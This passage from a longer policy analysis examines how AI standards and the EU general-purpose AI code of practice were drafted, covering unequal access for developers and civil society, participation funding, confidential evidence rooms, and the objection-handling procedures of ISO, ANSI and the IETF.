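Drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time. A company can submit the internal policy it already follows, and everyone else then argues about changes to that text. A critic with no comparable document has to write one or accept the company's text as the starting point.

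JTC 21 had to decide how much to base its work on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The consumer and union bodies had no automatic right to attend the international committee that wrote this standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that large technology companies pushed to reuse it, and that the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The companies had a reasonable argument, because one standard for all markets is cheaper to follow than several. But the Commission said that the standard dealt with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

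*Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined the records of 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published a draft, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, while public-interest groups had 0.7. After publication, industry sent about 81% of the comments and public-interest groups about 4%. Industry's advantage was therefore about 120 to one while officials were still drafting the rules and about 20 to one after publication.

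The number of contacts doesn't measure influence by itself. The law required the EPA to base these limits partly on what the best-performing plants already achieved, so officials had to ask companies for data. An AI forum would also need to ask developers many questions. A conversation about how a test works could turn into one about what the standard should require, with no critic there to notice.

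A later comment period may not make up for this. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes that agencies made between 1994 and 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of all comments rose. The rules had attracted little public attention, so the pattern may be weaker for a prominent subject like AI. Businesses may have had more influence because they wrote better comments, but they could afford to, so the inequality would remain.

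A convener can keep a public log of every contact about the standard, starting on the day it decides to hold talks. It can also collect first proposals from all interest categories by the same date and publish them together before an editor starts drafting. Separate workshops for developers need the same kind of log.

### Paying for participation

EU Regulation 1025/2012 allows the Commission to fund the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment on JTC 21. They are called Annex III organisations, after the part of the regulation that sets the conditions for funding.

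The money pays for some staff, but Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. The conditions also exclude most other groups, because an organisation needs mandates from national bodies in at least two-thirds of EU countries. None of the civil society groups at the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop met this condition. Some groups take part by other routes, and the European Commission (2025) named the children's rights group 5Rights and the equality network Equinet among the participants. But the regulation has no funded category for privacy, fair elections or education, all of which AI systems can affect.

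In 2025 ANEC used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to spread the work across a new task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. According to ANEC, the experts received training in Brussels, met officials from the Commission's AI Office and were also to follow JTC 21 through their national bodies. The national route is useful because national delegations have votes and ANEC doesn't. ANEC also received money to train civil society groups and prepare a fundamental rights checklist for commenting on the drafts. It doesn't report that any draft changed as a result, so the task force is better evidence of how to recruit people than of how to influence a standard.

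Such grants also run out, and a standard that takes five years to develop requires someone who can stay for all five. The same fund had earlier helped ANEC recruit the expert who represented it when JTC 21 was starting, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*.

More money won't help if nobody wants to do the work. Giovannini once asked a coalition of 15 groups that specialised in AI policy how to reword vague legal requirements, and got no replies. Saint-Aubin thought unions would lack experts even with more funding. A shared office can make participation less demanding by following the meetings, explaining what is at stake and asking specialists for help with particular clauses. ETUC already does some of this by email, which lets a British union official contribute when she has time.

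From 1989 to 1996, the Canadian province of Ontario required companies and public utilities to pay in advance for groups to question their projects at public hearings. Under the Intervenor Funding Project Act, a group could apply for money before a hearing on certain energy or environmental matters. Before making an award, a panel considered whether the group represented a distinct interest, needed the money, had a clear plan for spending it and had tried to join forces with similar groups.

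Groups examining a 25-year plan by Ontario Hydro, an electricity utility, received roughly C$20 million. The utility withdrew the plan in 1993, before the hearing board had decided on it. Companies could fairly complain about paying for long hearings that they did not control. The government let the Act lapse when it reached its expiry date. Ontario's energy regulator can still order utilities to cover participants' costs, but it generally does so afterwards, which is little help to a group that can't pay an expert in the meantime.

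An AI forum could charge large developers a levy and let an independent panel distribute it under similar tests. The panel should apply these tests to companies too. A small-firm expert told Gornet that standards work had "too many of one voice", that of larger companies, and that smaller ones generally wanted more specific instructions. Small firms sometimes overcome this imbalance without help. The firm whose expert put in 300 hours a year gained influence over much bigger companies, then offered to help them comply with the standards. The panel might reasonably expect a firm that earns money from such work to pay for its own seat.

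### Whether funding compromises critics

A critic who depends on a developer's money may soften an objection to keep the funding. A government grant can have the same effect when the government is in a hurry to finish the standard. Either funder can also avoid objections by choosing agreeable groups from the start.

Some funded critics speak freely. ANEC depends partly on EU money, yet Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute that policymakers should either fund civil society much better or stop using standards to carry out public policy. The institute's study, which described industry's dominance of standards committees at length, received money from a university ethics laboratory linked to IBM. These cases don't show whether other funded groups have held back criticism.

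Refusing all funding wouldn't make critics independent, because only those with rich supporters would attend. The convener can reduce the risk that funding influences critics by having a panel independent of the payer choose the recipients. Grants should last for the whole negotiation. The panel should be able to stop them for missing work or misuse of money, but not for opposing a draft.

### A neutral technical secretariat

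A secretariat can save critics many hours by explaining each new draft in plain language, marking what has changed and answering technical questions. Small companies would benefit from this as much as critics. For the 20-day clause, the secretariat could calculate how the wait would affect a developer that releases four models a year, and test the result with different assumptions.

But writing the summaries gives the secretariat power over what participants notice. A volunteer may skip a change that the secretariat describes as "editorial". Both sides should therefore be able to correct the summaries, and the secretariat should always include the full text with them.

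Neutral staff may also be hard to find. The consultancy Ernst & Young had assessed earlier draft harmonised standards for the Commission, but it had industry clients and several people working on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. A secretariat needs a similar rule for its own staff, including anyone lent by developers or advocacy groups.

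### Joint fact-finding

Even a well-funded critic may lack the evidence to support an objection, and good evidence doesn't always persuade others. When ANEC worked on an international standard for the surface temperature of household appliances, it gathered data from burns hospitals to show that existing limits were unsafe. According to Giovannini, industry representatives still preferred those limits, probably because safer materials cost more. Critics of AI developers often have even less access to evidence, since the nearest equivalent to the hospital records is held by the developer's own testing team.

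In joint fact-finding, opposing parties agree on a question, a method and an investigator before anyone knows the answer. For the 20-day clause, they could ask how long outside evaluators need to find serious faults. Three teams could each examine the same two older models, whose faults the investigator already knows, and record the day they find each fault. The parties could agree beforehand that the forum will use the number of days the teams took to find 90% of the faults as its starting point.

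This test would replace two guesses with a measurement, but older models might be easier to examine than new ones. It would cost money and take months, and the forum would still have to decide whether missing 10% of serious faults is acceptable. Fact-finding is worth the delay only if the parties disagree mainly about facts.

In one American dispute over air-pollution research, industry was the critic that lacked the data. In 1993, Harvard researchers linked fine particles to higher death rates in six cities. The EPA relied on that study and a larger one for its 1997 standards, and industry groups demanded the underlying records. The researchers refused because they had promised participants confidentiality.

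The Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both the EPA and vehicle makers, chose an independent team under the statistician Daniel Krewski to examine the records. The team checked the data, tried other ways of analysing them, and in 2000 largely confirmed the original findings. It did this without publishing anyone's medical history, but the dispute continued, and members of Congress were still demanding the raw data more than a decade later.

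### Confidential evidence rooms

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Unpublished test records can reveal an unreleased product or a training method to competitors. Results from dangerous-capability tests may include working attack code or instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Test questions also lose their value if they leak, because developers may end up training later models on them. These reasons are strong for raw test outputs but much weaker for the number of days a test took or the share of faults that evaluators found.

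A confidential evidence room, physical or online, lets selected people examine material that the forum can't publish. It would need rules such as these:

- The developer provides an index of the records and signs a statement that it has left out nothing relevant.
- Critics choose two or three qualified readers with no ties to a competing developer. The readers can request further analyses, and the participation fund pays for their time.
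- The readers may publish their conclusions. A neutral reviewer decides which details to remove after hearing the developer's concerns.
- If a developer won't provide the records behind a claim, the forum gives that claim no weight.

The last rule still lets a developer protect a secret, but not use it to win an argument. If some material is too dangerous to share even in this room, a government laboratory with the necessary security clearance could check it and report the result.

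If the records persuade the readers that five days is enough, they can't fully explain to their own organisations why they changed their minds, and colleagues may suspect that the developer has won them over. Having more than one reader, from groups with different views, makes this suspicion less likely. The confidentiality agreement should also cap what a reader has to pay for an accidental leak, since few people would volunteer if they could lose their homes.

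Critics may also need to share evidence confidentially. Suppose a former employee says that a developer ended an evaluation early to meet a release date, but fears being identified. The forum can't fairly rely on that claim unless the developer has a chance to answer it. A neutral reader could check the account against the developer's records and give the developer enough detail to respond without naming the person.

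## Running the drafting meetings: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Evidence also has to reach the people who write the text, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how much this depends on who meets them, when, and in which forum. The EU ran a very large open forum alongside a small closed one, and both developers and critics complained about the result.

General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or making images. The AI Act requires developers to document these models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

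### Ten months of drafting

The European Commission's AI Office opened a public consultation in July 2024, checked who was eligible to take part in the talks, and held an online opening meeting on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants could join any of four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and company governance.

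The participants commented on the code but did not write it or vote on it. The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. It chose them partly for their independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome. Because nobody could win by bringing more voters, seats mattered less than on a standards committee, and participants instead needed a chance to persuade the 13 drafters.

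Each draft opened a new round of working group meetings, written comments and separate workshops for developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation and is the source of the figures below for the first two drafts.

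| Text | Published | Time for written comments | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | No figure given |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The three drafts together had about 60 days of comment time. A WTO code of good practice for standards bodies, which doesn't bind the AI Office, sets a minimum of 60 days for comments on a single draft, unless there is an urgent problem such as a safety risk.

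The second round was shorter than it looks, because members of the governance and copyright groups had to send written comments before they could hear the chairs explain the draft. Comments were due on 15 January, the governance group met on 16 January and the copyright discussion took place on 17 January, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The AI Office planned the developers' workshops for the following week, when developers could respond to everything that had come up.

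The chairs were short of time and warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached yet. A participant whose objection had produced no change therefore couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it or not considered it. Much of the time pressure came from the AI Act's May deadline, only nine months after the Act came into force.

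### The working groups and the developer workshops

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a similar German group, investigated the process through interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory published their findings in April 2025 as *Coded for Privileged Access*. According to the report, working group participants submitted questions before each meeting through Slido, an online tool, and could vote for one another's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments.

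The Commission describes the meetings more favourably, saying that participants could give spoken feedback, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions through polls. Corporate Europe Observatory also mentions that people could apply for a speaking slot, but complains that the deadline sometimes passed before the document had arrived. The two accounts probably describe the same meetings, in which a few people with slots could speak while everyone else voted and watched.

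Developers could attend these meetings too, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) explained that developers should be able to discuss the code directly with its drafters because it was addressed to them. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised to give high-level minutes to everyone in the wider process.

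The Commission named the written consultation and the developer workshop as the two sources for the first draft, in an announcement reproduced in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Everyone had been able to contribute in writing, but only developers had been able to discuss the subject with the chairs before a draft existed.

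Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the AI Office never circulated the promised minutes. The Commission did not reply to the group's questions before publication. The sources are anonymous, so the claim is not certain, but the Commission could easily have refuted it by pointing to the minutes.

Civil society groups had their own workshop on 24 March 2025, six days before the last deadline for comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said officials told participants there that only minor changes were still possible. The chairs had already scheduled their fourth round of developer workshops for the same week.

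### Two complaints that are both accurate

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on, while other participants had little contact with the drafters. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which described the workshops as an additional channel for developers. The Commission could have defended itself better by arguing that developers needed the extra channel.

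Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Two lawyers, Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, had made a similar case in a November 2024 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They calculated that developers were only about 4% of the participants. They also pointed out that the AI Act lets the AI Office "invite" developers to help draw up a code, while other groups may "support" the process, and took this wording to mean that developers should have a more prominent role. They thought that treating every view as equal, including views with no technical basis, could produce an unusable code.

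The disagreement is partly about whether to count participants or organisations. Developers made up 4% of the 1,000 participants, or 40 people. Corporate Europe Observatory counted organisations and found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the developer workshops, so the list had just over 30 names, or about 8% of the organisations. Google was right that developers were a small minority by either count.

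Industry supplied nearly half of the participants and civil society 11%, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*. Most of these businesses did not build general-purpose models, and their interests differed. A trade association might repeat the developers' arguments, but a company that builds products on someone else's model may want the model's developer to disclose more, and a publisher may want payment for its books.

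Headcounts are also a poor measure of access to the chairs. Suppose 200 organisations attend a working group meeting and the chairs answer ten questions, so one organisation in 20 gets an answer. If 30 developers then attend a workshop and the chairs answer ten questions there, one in three gets an answer, and a developer's average chance is nearly seven times as high. Google was describing the working group meetings, where developers are outnumbered, while its critics were describing the workshops.

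Voting on questions made both problems worse. In a group of 200, even a good question that matters greatly to 30 developers would struggle to reach the top ten, as would one from the only children's rights group in the meeting. Voting is a reasonable way to find out what most people want to know, but a drafter also needs to hear objections that only one participant knows enough to make. A chair could take five questions by votes and choose the other five for their substance, with at least one from each interest category.

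Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave developers direct access in return. This is a fair description of the bargain, but it doesn't explain why the chairs could not also have met civil society separately in October.

The two sides shared one worry, about the outside consultants the AI Office had hired to help run the process. Padova and Thess objected that such firms should not screen participants' comments or draw conclusions from them. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the consultants did review or summarise written comments, and the group found that all three firms had ties to developers. Wavestone, the lead firm, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management,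 told the group that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. A convener should probably change an arrangement that both a developers' lawyer and an anti-lobbying group object to.

### How the list of risks changed

The longest argument about the safety part of the code was over which risks developers must assess. Making a risk compulsory added substantial work, because the third draft required developers to define levels of that risk, including one they would treat as unacceptable.

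| Text | Risks that every covered developer had to assess | Fundamental rights and child safety |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Otherwise outside the main list |
| Second draft | A similar list, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Most other rights risks became "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Discrimination joined privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on a list for "potential consideration" |
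| Final text | The same four | Developers must examine whether these and other risks are systemic for their model |

Accounts differ on when the two tiers began. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) finds them in the first draft, while *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) dates them to the second. Either way, most rights risks were already in the lower tier before the third draft. The third draft moved discrimination there too and made it clearer that assessing any of these risks was optional. A developer had to select one only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

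The drafters argued that other parts of the AI Act, and other EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt with these risks better. In an explainer published with the draft, they added that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

Because the reasons were public, critics could answer each one. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, went through the other laws in turn. The platform law's duty to assess risks, for example, applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not cover a developer whose model reached people through other companies' smaller products. Most of the AI Act's own rights protections apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models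 inside them. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the tool for bias, but it can't retrain the model.

CDT also noticed that, as a side effect, the draft required outside assessors to check only the risks the developer had selected. If a developer decided that discrimination was not worth assessing, the outside assessor had no duty to question that decision.

The legal dispute was over the definition of systemic risk. The AI Act describes such a risk as specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, which favours the drafters' narrow reading, but the same sentence also refers to a model's reach and includes harm to fundamental rights among the relevant effects. On the narrow reading, discrimination doesn't qualify, because older and weaker models discriminate too. On a broader reading, it becomes systemic when thousands of products depend on the same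 biased model. CDT argued that discrimination qualified even on the narrow reading, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

Children's rights, digital rights and research organisations jointly told the Commission in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* that protections against child sexual abuse material could not be optional. They rejected the appeal to existing company frameworks because nearly all of them left out human rights and child abuse. They also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the code so that more companies would sign it. Members of the European Parliament and others who had negotiated the AI Act sent a separate letter disputing the drafters' reading of the law.

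Some developers objected to the same appendix for the opposite reason. In its *EU AI Act* comments, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, called the compulsory list a fundamental problem that could exclude smaller companies and researchers. The chairs could not satisfy both groups by making the list longer or shorter.

The final text removed the "optional" tier. Torchio and Goodger welcomed this and reported that companies signing the code must systematically analyse whether other risks, such as those to mental health or from child sexual abuse material, are systemic. But the code still names only four risks that every covered developer must treat as systemic. Developers must assess whether discrimination is a systemic risk and document their reasoning, but they may conclude that it is not. This requirement gave the critics more than they had in March but less than they had asked for.

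### The hundred days after the last comments

The comment period on the third draft ended on 30 March. The final text appeared 102 days later, well past the May deadline. There was no further round of open comments. All the extra time went into the closed part of the process, though it could have given a small civil society group time to study a new version.

Members of the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less transparent from around the third draft. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was meeting privately with a few leading American companies and had given them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had until recently been a senior Commission official. After publication, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had not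 consulted Parliament on significant late changes, although most developers had reportedly received the full final draft. Andrews quoted their letter in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

None of these people published records of the meetings, and the word "reportedly" suggests that the members of Parliament were partly relying on others. Showing engineers a nearly final text can make sense, since they may spot a test that nobody can run. But the Commission could have sent the same file to everyone on the same day and asked them to report only errors and unworkable clauses.

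EU law has no procedure for drafting codes of practice. Torchio and Goodger explain that this leaves much to the Commission's discretion, and they recommend official guidelines. The Commission has required its managers to publish their meetings with lobbyists since January 2025, but the 13 drafters were outside experts. A lobbyist's private conversation with one of them could therefore go unpublished, even though it might matter more than a meeting with an official.

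The US Federal Communications Commission has a more useful model. In most of its rulemakings, anyone who privately argues a case to the agency's decision-makers must file a public summary of who attended and what they argued, usually within two business days. Most private contact must stop about a week before the commissioners vote. An AI forum could apply the same rules to private contact with its chairs, vice-chairs and secretariat, and let a neutral reviewer remove trade secrets from the summaries. The rules should cover critics as well as developers, because a well-connected safety group can also lobby a chair privately.

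### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Google said it would also sign, but warned that the code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI were also early signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

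Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would "throttle" the development of the most advanced models in Europe. Meta had made much the same criticisms of the second draft in a confidential paper, and it announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign. Any particular late clause is therefore unlikely to have caused the refusal, and the concessions in the third draft did not persuade Meta to sign.

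Developers still had leverage over the drafting because they could refuse to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if developers did not sign it, so officials wanted to give them enough to get their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had weakened its position by treating signatures as the measure of success. It could instead have relied on the Act's binding duties and its own fallback powers. A convener who announces early that a text needs a certain company's support shows that company how much leverage it has.

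Critics could threaten to leave, but this gave them less leverage. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would get weaker without them, though they also worried that their presence would make the process look fairer than it was.

### What changes in the text can prove

Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. The matching wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that their request caused the change.

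Pressure for a lighter code also came from outside the companies. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and the US government later criticised the code in a letter to the Commission. The drafters also had a legal argument for the change, which they might have reached on their own. Corporate Europe Observatory saw only some of the lobbying papers, so readers can't tell from its report how many requests from Google and Microsoft failed.

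After the third draft, the law firm Slaughter and May noted that industry bodies were complaining about "burdensome" external risk assessments. The final code kept the assessments but exempted models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed. On copyright, the third draft replaced a firm duty to check other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", as developers wanted. But the technology trade group CCIA Europe complained that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse in the final code.

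Critics lost other protections late in the drafting. The second draft had contained a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, and Torchio and Goodger list its removal among the main changes in the final text. They judged the final code an acceptable compromise but thought concessions to industry had put its aims at risk. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said developers had won important concessions and Parliament had secured important provisions on rights and copyright.

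Gardhouse and colleagues concluded that industry participation had significantly shaped the code. They are probably right, but one of them also co-wrote the article by Nemitz and Oueslati, which they cite, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A stronger test would compare all the dated submissions with the changes in each draft, as Yackee and Yackee did for American rules. Even that would miss unrecorded influence, such as the chairs never proposing a clause because they expected a developer to refuse it.

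The available evidence suggests that developers had earlier and closer access to the drafters, and that several important changes favoured them, but that they did not control the text. After critics and legislators made organised objections, the drafters partly reversed their position on rights. Those objections came in the few weeks when the critics had both a draft and the drafters' reasons.

### Choices for the next set of meetings

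People speak more freely in separate sessions, as they do in private interviews, so these sessions are worth keeping. The EU erred by offering them to one side for five months before offering them to the other. A convener can give each interest category a session of the same length at each stage, including before the first draft, and then bring the categories together to test what the chairs have heard.

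For the hypothetical 20-day clause, developers might tell the chairs in their session that setting up secure access takes eight days, while the evaluators might say in theirs that it takes two if the developer prepares beforehand. Neither claim should enter the draft until both groups have heard it and had a chance to reply in the joint session. The chairs can spend more time with engineers if they need it to understand a technical point, but they should record the extra hours and offer critics a briefing on the same subject.

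To give each group equal time, the chairs first need to decide how many hours they can spare. With 12 hours per draft, they could spend three with developers, three with civil society and academics, three with other businesses and three in the joint session. A small group that attends its own session and the joint one would spend no more than six hours. Adding more open meetings with hundreds of people would take more of its time and be less useful to it.

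The chairs should publish minutes at least a week before the comment period closes, so that people can still respond to them. The minutes should include the arguments made and the names of the organisations present, but can leave out who said what if participants need anonymity to speak openly. The convener should also publish a list of participants at the start. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for one and did not get it, so she wrote down names from her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

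The AI Act's nine months were too short for a 60-day comment period on every draft. The AI Office could have asked for two drafts instead of three and allowed at least 30 days outside the holidays for comments on each, with the working groups meeting in the first ten days. Fewer drafts would give critics fewer chances to catch a late change, so the convener should reserve a final fortnight for comments on anything new. The AI Office could have fitted that fortnight into its last 102 days without delaying the EU code.

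Each draft should come with a marked-up comparison with the previous draft and a short reason for every major change. The third draft partly did this, which improved the argument over rights. CDT could dispute the drafters' reliance on the platform law because the drafters had named it. Otherwise, CDT would have had to guess their reason, and the chairs could have dismissed the guess as a misunderstanding.

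In November 2025 the Commission began work on a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which Torchio and Goodger had already identified as a chance to improve the procedure. It again appointed outside experts as chairs and invited a wide range of participants. There were two working groups instead of four, one on the duties of companies that build generative systems and one on the duties of those that use them. The first draft came out on 17 December 2025, and participants had until 23 January 2026 to comment. This gave them 37 days, compared with two weeks for the first draft of the earlier code.

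That is an improvement, although the Commission again put the comment period over Christmas. The narrower subject also made the work easier for a group with one or two staff to follow. It is less clear whether the Commission gave civil society the same access to the chairs as developers had, or kept a public record of private contacts with the chairs.

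## Recording, weighing and answering objections

Drafters may misread an objection or merge it with someone else's, and the objector sees only that the next draft is unchanged. To prevent this, a forum needs a fixed procedure for handling objections. The secretariat numbers each objection and copies it word for word. It asks whoever holds relevant evidence to provide it, and lets the people whom the objection challenges reply. Someone then decides whether to change the draft, writes down the reasons and sends them to the objector with any new wording.

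Older standards bodies have used parts of this process for decades. ISO has a good form for recording objections, and ANSI has a strong requirement to answer them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has the clearest account of how to weigh them.

### ISO's comment table

ISO collects comments in a table with one row per comment. The commenter gives the clause and line, marks the comment as general, technical or editorial, explains the problem and proposes new wording. The committee records its decision in the last column, using terms such as "accepted", "accepted in part" or "not accepted".

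Asking for new wording is useful because drafters can adopt or reject "replace 20 with 40" but can do little with "20 days is inadequate". Some people can see a problem without knowing the solution, though, so an AI forum should let them leave the column for new wording blank.

Under ISO/IEC rules, a committee draft stays open for comment for at least eight weeks. The comments come from national standards bodies and recognised partner organisations, so an individual critic has to persuade one of them to submit an objection. Within four weeks of the comment period closing, the secretariat circulates all the comments and proposes a next step, which may be a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the voting stage. If it proposes to skip the meeting, it must show how it dealt with each comment, and any two participating countries can still force a meeting.

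The next draft goes to a 12-week vote. Countries can vote in favour without explanation, but a vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. The draft fails if more than a quarter of the counted votes are negative. If 20 participating countries vote for it and ten against, it fails, but if four of the ten gave no technical reasons, the count becomes 20 to six and it passes. A critic who persuades a national body to vote against the draft should therefore make sure that the body submits its reasons with the vote.

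After the vote, the secretariat has 12 weeks to circulate a report with every comment and its own observation on each. The rules do not expressly require the observation to include reasons, so a bare "not accepted" may be enough. At the final vote, the committee can no longer make technical changes, and it files all comments as "noted for future consideration". A critic who first spots a fault at that stage can help defeat the draft but can't get it corrected before the vote.

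### ANSI's written answers

ANSI has stricter rules about giving reasons. An organisation that writes an American National Standard must try to resolve every objection related to the draft, and must tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. If the objector still disagrees, the organisation must tell them about their right to appeal. ANSI counts an objection as resolved only when the objector accepts the outcome.

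The organisation then sends each unresolved objection to everyone who votes on the standard and explains how it tried to resolve the objection. The voters may respond, keep their vote or change it. The organisation also sends them any substantive change to the text and opens the change to another round of public comment.

The invented forum of 30 members passed the five-day wait by 22 votes to eight. Under ANSI's procedure, the 22 would have had to see the critics' objections and the answers to them before their votes became final. The business customers might have voted the same way, but they could not have claimed later that they hadn't been told what five days of testing would miss.

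People can also object before a draft exists. For 30 days after a new project is announced, anyone may claim in writing that it duplicates or conflicts with another American standard. The organisation must then meet the objector within 90 days, although the meeting's outcome does not bind it.

ANSI allows organisations to treat late or unrelated comments as proposals for a new project. This is reasonable, but it also lets a committee postpone awkward points. If a critic says that the 20-day clause should also cover models used only internally, the committee could reply that this is a separate subject. A clear mandate makes it easier to check whether that is true.

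Public bodies can follow these rules too. The information technology laboratory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, follows them. NIST (2025) requires the laboratory to answer timely written requests for information about a new project within 30 days of the comment deadline.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no formal members and therefore no list of voters. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the group decides by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) sets out what this should mean. The title refers to the habit of asking a room to hum for or against a proposal, which gives the chair a sense of opinion without counting hands.

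Its main claim is that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. Addressing an objection means understanding it, working out what will happen if the text stays the same, and giving the objector a reasoned explanation. Accommodating it means changing the text. In one example, an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is simpler. The objection is correct and the others agree with it, but they may still choose X because they already have working code similar to it and think an untested design is riskier.

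Resnick therefore wants chairs to look for unanswered objections rather than for agreement. People are more likely to bring up serious faults when a chair asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why. Asking whether everyone is happy with it leads them to state their preferences instead.

A hypothetical case shows why counting supporters is not enough to establish consensus. Suppose 100 people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. If nobody answers the objection, the group has not reached consensus, because it has ignored a technical problem.

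In the second, a small group of experts has considered and rejected one engineer's preferred algorithm. The engineer gets 100 people, mostly colleagues, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information, and nobody replies. The chair may then find rough consensus with five people in favour and 100 against. Resnick calls this the most controversial case and admits that an appeal over it would be very hard to settle. Under this approach, the silent recruits in the 1980 vote on plastic conduit would not have changed the result.

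The same reasoning applies to small forums. If one evaluator knows that an important test takes 25 days to run, a 20-day wait is too short for that test even if the other 29 members are content with it.

Resnick also warns against two kinds of false agreement. In the first, objectors get tired and give up. In the second, two people find faults in each other's proposals and agree to stop objecting, so both faults stay in the text. The group still has to answer a sound objection after the person who made it has lost interest.

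The document does not bind the IETF, and not everyone there accepted its account of rough consensus. *Review of* (2013), a critique posted to an IETF mailing list while the document was still a draft, argued that it changed the IETF's practice rather than clarifying it. The reviewer wanted it to cite the older guidelines, under which the "dominant view" of a group prevails. In the published version, the drafters quoted those guidelines and openly disagreed with them. This is a fair example of addressing an objection without accommodating it, whether or not the critique prompted the response.

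Rough consensus is harder to apply to AI safety. Internet engineers can often build two designs and see which works, but nobody can run a comparable test for a danger that has not yet appeared. The method also relies heavily on the chair's technical judgement. Resnick thinks only "sufficiently well-informed" responses should count, which is sensible when a sales department writes in about an algorithm. But in an AI forum, someone who was wrongly refused a loan because of a bank's model may know nothing about the model and still have a sound objection.

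### What US agencies owe to commenters

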